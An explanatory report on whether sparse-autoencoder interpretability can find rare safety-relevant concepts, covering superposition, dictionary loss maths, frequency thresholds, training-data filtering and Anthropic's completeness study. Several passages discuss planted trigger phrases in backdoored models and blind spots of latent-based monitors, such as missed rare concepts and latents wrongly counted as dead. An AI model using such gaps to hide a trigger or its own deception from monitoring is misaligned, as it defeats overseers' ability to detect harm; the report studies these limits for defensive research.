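# Can feature-based interpretability find safety-relevant concepts that are rare in the training data?

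## Features, sparse autoencoders and what "rare" means

Feature-based interpretability methods split a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can name, in order to work out what the network is computing. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner computations rather than only its inputs and outputs. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activity of the first. Safety researchers hope these tools will show when a model is dealing with a dangerous subject or following a hidden rule. But the tools are trained on large samples of mostly ordinary text, and some of the concepts that matter most for safety hardly ever appear in it.

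"Concept" here means a category that a person can name, such as "a racial slur" or "modifying a pathogen". Researchers sometimes use the word more broadly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also applies it to units of information that a network uses but that people have no word for.

### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

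A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and later layers build on that list until the last one predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the main list is called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this stream, so information from early layers can persist into later ones.

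Anyone who has the model can record all of these numbers for any input and overwrite them to see what changes, but interpreting them is harder. An obvious first attempt is to take a single neuron, one entry in the list inside a layer, and look for the inputs that make it large. This sometimes works, but often the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monitor that used this neuron to detect Korean would also flag academic citations.

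### Concepts as directions

If single neurons carry no stable meaning, combinations of them might. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the first and second of three neurons firing together mean "cat", the first and third mean "chair", and the second and third mean "bread". Any such combination, in fixed proportions, is a direction in the space of activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent each concept as one such direction, and the strength of a concept in an activation is roughly the length of the activation's projection onto that direction. From here on, "feature" means a direction that represents a concept, whether or not any tool has found it.

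The classic evidence for the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, also point to how networks are built, since most of their arithmetic is linear and a later layer can pick out a direction in a single step. However, Barez and colleagues list cases in which models appear to use curved or otherwise nonlinear structures, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. A tool that looks only for directions may therefore miss a concept stored in some other shape, even if the concept is common.

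### Superposition

A space of *n* dimensions can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a large model presumably has use for far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models get around this limit by representing concepts as directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

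The price is interference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it out. Let feature *i* have strength xᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length one, and let h be the activation, the sum of all the features present. Projecting h onto wᵢ gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the value we want. The rest is cross-talk from every other active feature, in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with wᵢ. If most features are absent most of the time, most terms in the sum are zero and the cross-talk stays small.

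Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the trained network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. It registers as a negative number on the other two, which the network's final step sets to zero.

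Superposition is workable because features are rare. Zhao infers that rare or unimportant features are easier to pack together because they seldom collide, while frequent ones tend to get cleaner directions. A rare concept, if it has a direction at all, is therefore likely to be in a crowded part of the space.

Superposition remains an unproven explanation for what happens in large language models, and neurons can become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss,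 so it favours the polysemantic neuron. The team had hoped to build language models with interpretable neurons from the start. Because of results like this one, they decided to analyse finished models instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

The tool they used relies on the observation that a dataset covers a great many concepts but a single text contains only a few of them. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders for discovery, starts from the same observation. If features follow this pattern too, it should be possible to reconstruct any one activation from a few directions drawn from a very large set.

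Researchers first run a lot of text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. The sparse autoencoder then treats each activation x in two steps. The first step, the encoder, computes one number for every unit in the stock:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, bᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A unit whose number comes out above zero is active, or "fires". The second step, the decoder, assigns each unit a direction dᵢ and adds up the directions in proportion to the numbers:

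x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is one more learned offset. The result x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, in the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet:

loss = average over tokens of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes activity. Without it, training could spread every activation thinly over thousands of units, and the units would have no stable meaning, because many different sets of directions would rebuild the data equally well. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and it has to be high enough to keep the units from mixing concepts together but not so high that the autoencoder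 throws information away. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the fᵢ and lengthening the dᵢ to match, which would change nothing else.

Two common variants control sparsity in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep the *k* largest encoder outputs for each token and set the others to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each unit and set any output that doesn't exceed it to zero.

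Most papers use "feature" both for a unit of a sparse autoencoder and for the thing the unit is meant to find. In this report, a "latent" is the unit, and a "dictionary" is the full set of latents with their directions. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for lay readers, mentions latents for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent as reconstruction error.

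Latents have no labels when training ends. An analyst or a language model proposes a label for each one after looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Russian and Greek. When Templeton and colleagues set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Nobody had specified the bridge as a concept to find, and the method appeals for safety work because it might also find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

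This lack of instructions also puts rare concepts at risk. The loss is an average over tokens. Suppose that without their own latents, two concepts would cause the same reconstruction error on each token where they occur. If one occurs on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a million, leaving out the second adds a thousand times less to the loss. When the dictionary's size is limited, training will therefore tend to assign latents to concepts that reduce the loss more. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency in text is a good predictor of whether the dictionary has a latent for it.

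Rarity also makes it harder to tell concepts apart. Zhao points out that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that aims only at reconstruction can reliably separate them. This seldom matters for common concepts because they appear in many contexts, but a concept found in a few dozen documents of a single kind may never appear without the style and vocabulary of those documents.

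### Four kinds of rarity

The word "rare" covers at least four different situations, and they call for different remedies.

A concept can be rare in four senses. It may be rare in the text used to train the model, in which case the model may have no separate feature for any tool to find. It may be rare in the data used to train the dictionary, which is a separate and usually smaller collection. The model may then represent the concept while the dictionary lacks a latent for it, and training the dictionary on more text about the subject might help. The concept may be rare in what users send to the deployed model. Or it may be missing from every sample the analyst has, leaving nothing to test a latent on.

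The first two frequencies are easy to confuse, and experiments often cannot separate them. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a data mixture very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, and they say this leaves it unclear which of the two frequencies determines whether a concept gets a latent.

Some examples spread over the four as follows. The entries are judgements about what such collections probably contain; they do not come from counts.

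| Concept | Model's training data | Dictionary's training data | Deployment | Analyst's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, lies and social bias, as things that texts contain or discuss | common | common, if the data is web text | fairly common | easy to collect |
| Detailed modification of a pathogen | rare | rare, unless someone adds it | rare | few, and hard to obtain |
| A planted trigger phrase | rare, confined to the planted examples | probably absent | absent until someone uses it | absent |

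A planted trigger phrase is a string that someone has slipped into the training data so that the model behaves differently whenever the string appears. This case shows the differences between the four kinds most clearly. There may be enough planted examples for the model to learn the phrase thoroughly, but an analyst who trains a dictionary on ordinary web text would have no reason to include any of them.

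The top row needs a qualification, because text about lying is common, but a model's own lying to its user is a different concept and possibly a much rarer one. Templeton and colleagues report latents related to dangerous or harmful concepts, including slurs, deception and bioweapons. They warn against reading too much into them for a similar reason, which is that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Finding the common version of a dangerous-sounding concept is therefore only weak evidence that the method can find the rare version.

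A good latent for a rare concept can also look broken. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active, and a latent that never fires on a test sample counts as dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which introduced the TopK variant for language models, uses a sample of 10 million tokens. If a concept occurs at random on one token in a hundred million, even a flawless latent for it would fail to fire anywhere in such a sample about nine times out of ten. Barez and colleagues mention a looser rule of thumb, under which any latent that fires on fewer than one token in ten thousand may count as dead. This rule would classify latents for many rare concepts as dead. The label can matter because some training procedures periodically reset latents that don't fire so that they can learn something else.

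When a concept is rare in deployment, even a good latent for it can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in a million asks for help with a pathogen, and the matching latent fires on all of these but also on one harmless message in ten thousand. There will be about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

### What it takes to find a concept reliably

Finding a rare concept with a dictionary depends on four things. The model has to represent the concept distinctly enough to detect, the dictionary has to contain a latent for it, that latent has to fire on most cases of the concept and little else, and an analyst has to be able to find the latent and recognise what it represents. The following sections cover these in order, then remedies and rival methods.

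The third stage requires a latent to fire on most cases of a concept and on little else, and researchers have much better evidence on the second requirement than on the first. To test the second, Templeton and colleagues collected roughly a thousand passages on which a latent fired and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each one matched the proposed label. For the four latents they examined most closely, strong firings almost always matched, and weak ones less so. To test the first, they would have needed an unbiased collection of texts that contain the concept, including those on which the latent does not fire. They found this hard to do rigorously and at scale, so they used spot checks, such as the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. For a safety monitor, the lack of evidence on the first requirement is more worrying,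 since a missed case raises no alarm. This requirement is also harder to test for rarer concepts, because researchers can find encyclopedia articles on the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages but have no comparable source for a trigger phrase that only its author knows.

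## Whether the model itself represents a rare concept separately

Researchers train a dictionary on a model's activations, so the dictionary can only pick out distinctions that the activations already contain. If a model has never learned to tell pathogen modification from the rest of virology, neither a larger dictionary nor a labelled classifier will help. Some of the evidence on when models learn separate features for rare concepts comes from very small networks, where researchers choose the features themselves. The rest comes from a handful of experiments on language models, most of which measure something close to a feature rather than a feature itself.

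### When a small network drops a feature

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition also show what decides whether a feature survives at all. Each input x is a list of feature strengths. A feature is zero most of the time, and otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

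h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix W is the direction that the network assigns to feature *i*. If training shrinks that column to zero, h contains no trace of the feature. Training minimizes

loss = average over inputs of Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the feature's importance, a weight that the researchers set by hand. In a language model the nearest equivalent is probably how much a feature helps to predict the next token. This can be very different from how much a safety researcher cares about it.

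A network may ignore a feature, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues found that the transitions between these outcomes are abrupt. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a similar pattern in toy models with 1,000 features. More frequent features tend to have longer columns in the weight matrix W, and the column lengths cluster around 0 and 1, with few in between.

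A small example shows how frequency and importance affect whether a network represents a feature. Suppose the network has only one dimension for two independent features, the first present in a tenth of inputs (p₁ = 0.1) and the second in a thousandth (p₂ = 0.001). Elhage and colleagues consider three natural arrangements, and the loss for each is easy to calculate when the offsets b are zero.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Loss if both importances are 1 |
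|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rare feature | I₂p₂ / 3 | 0.00033 |
| Ignore the frequent feature | I₁p₁ / 3 | 0.033 |
| Store the two in opposite directions | p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂) / 6 | 0.000033 |

The 1/3 is the average square of a random number between 0 and 1. In the third arrangement, the network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU sets the negative reading on the other to zero. It makes errors only when both occur together, with an average squared error of 1/6 on each feature.

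Here, sharing the dimension gives a tenth of the loss that ignoring the rare feature does. Both losses are proportional to p₂, so making the rare feature even rarer would not change which arrangement has the lower loss. Making it less important could change this, because with these frequencies, dropping the rare feature gives the lower loss once its importance falls below about a nineteenth of the other feature's.

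Rarity alone can make a model drop a feature when more features share the available dimensions. Elhage and colleagues returned to the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, this time with all five equally important and each present 5 per cent of the time. When they made one feature rarer, the directions of the other four shifted towards it. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the rare feature's column went to zero, so the model no longer represented it. The likely reason is that in a pentagon the four common features interfere with one another even when the rare one is absent. That interference stays the same however rare the fifth feature becomes, while the benefit of representing it shrinks. A large language model presumably resembles this crowded case more than the two-feature one, although Elhage and colleagues say it is very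 unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

Something similar happens when language models learn facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. With 320,000 biographies, a model of 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when they made up a quarter of the text or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. Longer training barely helped. At 20 per cent, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Each biography was rare even at that share, appearing once in roughly 170 million tokens, because the share was spread over 320,000 people.

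Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model uses its capacity where it lowers the loss most, so it doesn't learn biographies that appear below some frequency. This threshold is lower for larger models. The experiment tested recall rather than features, so it concerns whether a model learns rare material at all, not how the model stores it.

A model can also learn a rare word only partly. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that training completely reshapes the vectors for frequent words, whereas the vectors for most less frequent words stay correlated with their random starting values. Part of what a model holds for a rare word is therefore left over from random initialization and has no meaning for an analyst to find.

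### How often a fact must occur before its representation is linear

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a frequency threshold for representations. It studies factual relations, such as between a country and its largest city, in the open models OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

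Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its vector for Miles Davis, at some middle layer, to a final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". The actual computation runs through many nonlinear layers. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear formula could stand in for it:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the vector for the subject, o is the final vector, and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. They estimated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes to the subject's vector affect the final vector. In their main test, they used the formula to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead, and counted how often such edits worked. They called this measure causality, and treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90 per cent of the edits succeeded.

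They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training data. This count correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations became almost perfectly linear once their subjects and objects had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The threshold was highest for the smallest model, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The stage of training made no difference. The OLMo snapshots were taken between 41 billion and 2 trillion training tokens, and relations above the threshold were linear even in the earliest.

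This result is somewhat at odds with the biography experiment, where 3,000 exposures had no effect. The difference may be due to model size, since the 70-million-parameter model is a hundredth the size of OLMo-7B, or to the tests, since one experiment measured exact recall and the other a property of whole relations. Either way, 1,000 occurrences should not be treated as a general rule.

The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. Each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still gave the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when shown a few examples first, but the edits worked only 44 per cent of the time. The model had the knowledge, but not in a form that one linear formula captures, and how it retrieves these facts is unknown. If harmful knowledge is stored the same way, a model may be able to answer a rare dangerous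 question using knowledge that a direction-based tool would miss.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to estimate a term's frequency in the training data from how linear its relation is. On relations not used to fit it, the estimate was within a factor of ten for about 70 per cent of terms. Estimates based only on the language model's confidence and accuracy were hardly better than guessing. A regression fitted on OLMo was within a factor of ten for 65 per cent of terms on GPT-J, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average. A regression fitted on GPT-J achieved 49 per cent on OLMo, compared with 41 per cent for guessing the average. The method was barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often two terms occur together.

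In principle, an outsider could use this to infer whether a model with undisclosed training data was trained on much text about a sensitive subject. But individual estimates can be far off. The true count for Princess Diana was 27,094, and the regression estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry.

### From facts to harmful concepts

These thresholds can't be applied directly to a concept such as deception. They are for linear relations, which are formulas for getting from one thing to another, such as from "France" to "Paris", whereas a feature for deception would indicate whether deception is present. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work, partly because the frequencies of those relations are much harder to count. They also observed frequencies without changing them, so something else that correlates with frequency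 might explain why frequent relations are linear.

It is hard to count how often an abstract concept occurs in training data. A text can be deceptive without containing the word "deception", and most texts that contain the word are probably honest. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 1,270 fitted metrics for criteria such as "active voice" and "provide context", the point in training at which models acquired a criterion was uncorrelated with how often its name occurred in the data. The experiment measured behaviour rather than activations, and a concept's name may be a poor guide to how often the concept itself occurs. Still, the result means that searching the training data for the word "manipulation" is not a reliable way to estimate whether a model represents the concept.

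Whether a concept looks linear also depends on how the researcher frames it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a seven-layer model of a board game that seemed at first to have no linear representation of the stones. When researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. A harmful concept that appears to be missing may likewise be present under a description nobody has tried.

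So the trend found for facts, but not the specific numbers, probably carries over to harmful concepts. I would expect a model to have a cleaner feature for racial slurs, which are common on the web, than for a particular laboratory technique, but we can't assume that the model has a feature for the technique just because it appears in the training data more than a certain number of times.

### Adding toxic text makes toxicity easier to read

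Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, directly varied how often one harmful concept appeared in the training data. They trained versions of the language model OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus varying amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan. 4chan's share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points.

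They began with their own toy model, a transformer with 12 features in four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other feature. When one group of features was scarce in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest. As they added data, its entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

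The researchers could not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B because nobody knows the full list of features. Instead, they trained a linear probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to classify 8,960 short texts as toxic or not. They compared the clean model with the one trained on the most forum text, 25 per cent. Average accuracy was higher in the forum-text model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points. That model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and about 11 in the other.

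The effect on steering was much larger. Steering means pushing the outputs of chosen heads along the toxicity direction while the model generates text, to make the text less toxic. Without steering, the model trained with 10 per cent forum text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one set of prompts, against 41.4 for the clean model. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.3 but the clean model's only to 36.3, and the two models then predicted ordinary text about equally well. With more than 10 per cent forum text, the benefit shrank, though the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

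These results support the idea that a model represents a concept more distinctly when it has seen more of it, but the direct evidence that probes can then detect the concept better is modest. Probes could already find a toxicity direction in the clean model, and extra text improved the average probe by about one point. The training text also grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models differ in more than their proportion of toxic text. And toxicity isn't very rare even in filtered data, which still contains insulting words in harmless contexts.

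### What filtering does to the concepts that remain

Developers commonly remove harmful text before training. If training on more toxic text makes toxicity easier to detect inside the model, removing that text should make any remaining toxicity harder to detect, so the filtering would weaken later monitoring. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity.

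The best evidence against a general rule that models don't represent rare concepts separately comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical content filtered out. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet linear probes could still tell medical tokens from non-medical ones almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered model, and the remaining gap closed as the models grew.

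Within the removed subject of medicine, however, probes on the filtered models struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models mostly separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognise medicine as a whole but not to distinguish topics within it. This would also explain why the results for toxicity differ, since a model trained on filtered text has still seen most toxic words in non-toxic uses.

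This pattern is discouraging for rare concepts. If a developer removed most of virology from the training data, a monitor could probably still detect that the model was processing something biological and unfamiliar. But it might not be able to distinguish vaccine research from an attempt to make a virus more transmissible, which is the distinction it must make. The loss matters less for coarser purposes. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.

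A model without dangerous knowledge may still need monitoring for it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the knowledge and resisted attempts to train it back in for up to 300 million tokens. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A filtered model may therefore handle dangerous material while its features for that material are at their weakest.

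O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models could do but not how they represented biology. They released the filtered models and an unfiltered one with the same architecture, so other researchers could train a dictionary on each and compare the latents for biology. This comparison would test the worry about filtering more directly than any of the experiments above.

### Rare concepts made of common parts

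A model can also handle a rare concept without a dedicated feature. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a feature for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together specify. Similarly, a model could represent "modifying a pathogen" when its features for pathogens and genetic modification are both strongly active. This is one possible reason a dictionary can lack a latent for a concept that the model can clearly use.

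In this situation, adding a single latent for the combination would lower the dictionary's training loss only slightly. Suppose the activation is d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions of length one and each already has a latent. The two latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, so a third would not reduce the reconstruction error. It would reduce the sparsity penalty, because two latents at strength 1 incur a penalty of 2λ, while one latent pointing along the sum would need a strength of √2 and incur about 1.41λ. The reduction is about 0.59λ on each token where the combination occurs. For a common combination, such as a famous city, this may be enough to produce a dedicated latent, even if the model has no separate feature for it. A rare combination occurs on so few tokens that using the latent for something else will usually lower the loss more.

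A latent for a combination therefore doesn't prove that the model treats the combination as a unit, and the model may still represent a combination that has no latent.

Composition helps a searcher who knows the parts. Both parts are common, so both probably have latents, and the searcher can check them on plenty of ordinary text. The searcher can then look for tokens on which both latents fire. Requiring both to fire has an advantage over using a single direction along d₁ + d₂. An activation with both parts at strength 1 has the same projection onto that direction as an activation with the first part alone at strength 2, but two separate latents distinguish them.

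Searching for a concept by combining features has limits, and most of them apply to rare harmful concepts. If a search for a large non-capital city in New York state accepts the two parts anywhere in a passage, it will wrongly flag a sentence about Chicago and Albany, where the parts occur on different tokens. The parts may also be too general to single out the concept. Much vaccine research involves pathogens and genetic modification, and if the model has no feature for what makes a particular modification dangerous, combining its other features won't capture that danger. The searcher also has to know which parts to combine. A dictionary with a million latents has about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them meaningless, so looking through combinations for an unknown danger is unrealistic.

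An arbitrary trigger phrase differs because no combination of ordinary concepts is equivalent to it. In the planted examples, the phrase determines what the model should write next, so recognising it reduces the training loss substantially each time it occurs. In the toy model's terms, the phrase is rare but important, which makes it a better candidate for its own direction than many concepts that are equally rare and much more dangerous.

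## How frequency decides which concepts a sparse autoencoder learns

A model may have a separate direction for a rare concept even when the sparse autoencoder has no latent for it. Training the autoencoder reduces the average loss over tokens, so the benefit of a latent is proportional to how often its concept occurs. A short calculation quantifies this, and the results of an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet fit it fairly well.

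### What a latent is worth

Take a concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. It has strength r whenever it occurs, and it occurs on a share p of tokens. Without a latent for it, each occurrence adds r² to the squared reconstruction error. With a latent that fires at strength f along a direction of length one, each occurrence instead costs

(r − f)² + λf

where the first term is the remaining error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The cost is lowest at f = r − λ/2, where it equals λr − λ²/4. Subtracting this from r² gives a saving of (r − λ/2)² per occurrence, so the latent lowers the expected loss by

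gain = p (r − λ/2)², if r is greater than λ/2.

If r is smaller than that, the penalty outweighs the improvement however common the concept is, so a latent for it does not lower the training loss.

A rare concept can make up for its rarity only by being much stronger. Suppose λ is 1 and a concept of strength 2 occurs on one token in a thousand. A concept that occurs on one token in a million would need a strength of about 48, or 24 times as much, for a latent representing it to be equally valuable.

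The other common types of autoencoder have the same bias, because the gain is still proportional to the concept's frequency, p. A JumpReLU autoencoder usually has a fixed penalty for each active latent, so the gain is p(r² − λ). A TopK autoencoder has no penalty, so the gain is pr² as long as the latent is among the *k* largest on the tokens where its concept occurs.

When the number of latents is fixed, the lowest loss comes from leaving out the concepts with the smallest gains. If all concepts are equally strong, these are the rarest ones. The frequency a concept needs to get a latent then depends on how quickly frequencies fall from the most common concept to the least common. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common word is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If concepts follow the same law, the *n*th has frequency c/*n* for some constant c, and a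 dictionary of N latents covers concepts down to a frequency of c/N. Reaching concepts a thousand times rarer would take a thousand times as many latents. This is only an illustration of how the cut-off changes with dictionary size, and it doesn't give the value of c.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) derive the same ordering from a more general model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), which is Zipf's law when α = 0. If every feature is either present or absent, the best dictionary of N latents has one latent for each of the N most common features. When α is above zero, the frequency of the rarest feature that gets a latent falls faster than 1/N as N grows.

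The assumption of perpendicular directions probably makes the calculation too favourable to rare concepts. If a general latent for virology already reconstructs most of the activation on text about modifying a pathogen, a more specific latent can only reduce the remaining error. If the general latent accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length, the effective r for the specific one drops to about 45 per cent of its original value. This may be typical, because many dangerous concepts are rare variants of common harmless ones. Rare features may also start with a smaller r, since less frequent features tend to have shorter directions in toy models.

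### The completeness study

Templeton and colleagues measured how coverage depends on frequency, using three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

To check whether a dictionary covered a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would fail, but it would barely pass if it added "especially Richard Feynman".

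Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had clear gaps. Although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and a wide range of frequencies, and estimated each frequency by searching for the name in text similar to the dictionary's training data. Elements mentioned often in that text almost always had a latent, and elements mentioned rarely or never did not.

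For each dictionary, the team worked out a threshold frequency, at which a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent. The threshold was similar in all four categories and always slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The counts of alive latents below are calculated from the reported shares of dead latents.

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Alive latents | Threshold frequency |
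|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34M | 65% | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Zipf's law predicts this 1/N scaling, and they speculate that the law may explain it. Because of dead latents, the largest dictionary's threshold was only about 11 times lower than the smallest's, even though it had 32 times as many latents.

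The scaling is more reliable than the exact thresholds. The search counted a name only when it had a space on either side. The researchers note that this includes some false matches, such as the verb "lead" for the element. It also misses names followed by a comma or full stop, and mentions in other languages. A concept at the threshold could therefore be more or less common than its count indicates.

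The matching procedure can also miss latents that exist. A latent for a borough might be the sixth strongest on the last token, or its automatic explanation might be too vague to pass. Some of the missing 40 per cent of boroughs may therefore have latents that the procedure missed, and the dictionary may represent others through a combination of more general latents.

For safety, the main limitation is that the frequency analysis covered only concepts with simple names, which abstract concepts such as deception lack. The threshold also gives only an even chance that the dictionary has a latent for a concept, which is a low standard for a monitor. For near certainty, a developer needs the concept to be more common than the threshold or the dictionary to be larger.

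Because the dictionaries' data was so similar to the model's, we also can't tell from the study whether the threshold depends on the dictionary's data or the model's. The calculation above involves only the dictionary's data, so experiments that change that data alone are a better test of it. These include work on missing latents for bioweapons, which a later section covers.

### Too few examples

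Even if a dictionary has room for a rare concept, the training data must contain enough examples for it to learn the concept. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears about ten times in 10 billion tokens. In a single pass through the data, which is what Templeton and colleagues used, each occurrence would affect training only once. Training would have to use these ten examples to set a latent's encoder and decoder weights, usually thousands of numbers because there is one of each for every dimension of the activation. If all ten examples came from one document, the latent could just as easily learn that document's style instead of the concept.

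A latent that learned such a concept would almost certainly be counted as dead, which usually means that it did not fire on a test sample of 10 million tokens. If a latent fires on one token in a billion, the chance that it does not fire in that sample is e^(−0.01), or about 99 per cent. We would need a sample of about 3 billion tokens for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fire at least once.

The test is already unreliable near the threshold of the 34M dictionary. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43 per cent chance of never firing in the sample. Some of the dictionary's 22 million dead latents may therefore be working latents for rare concepts.

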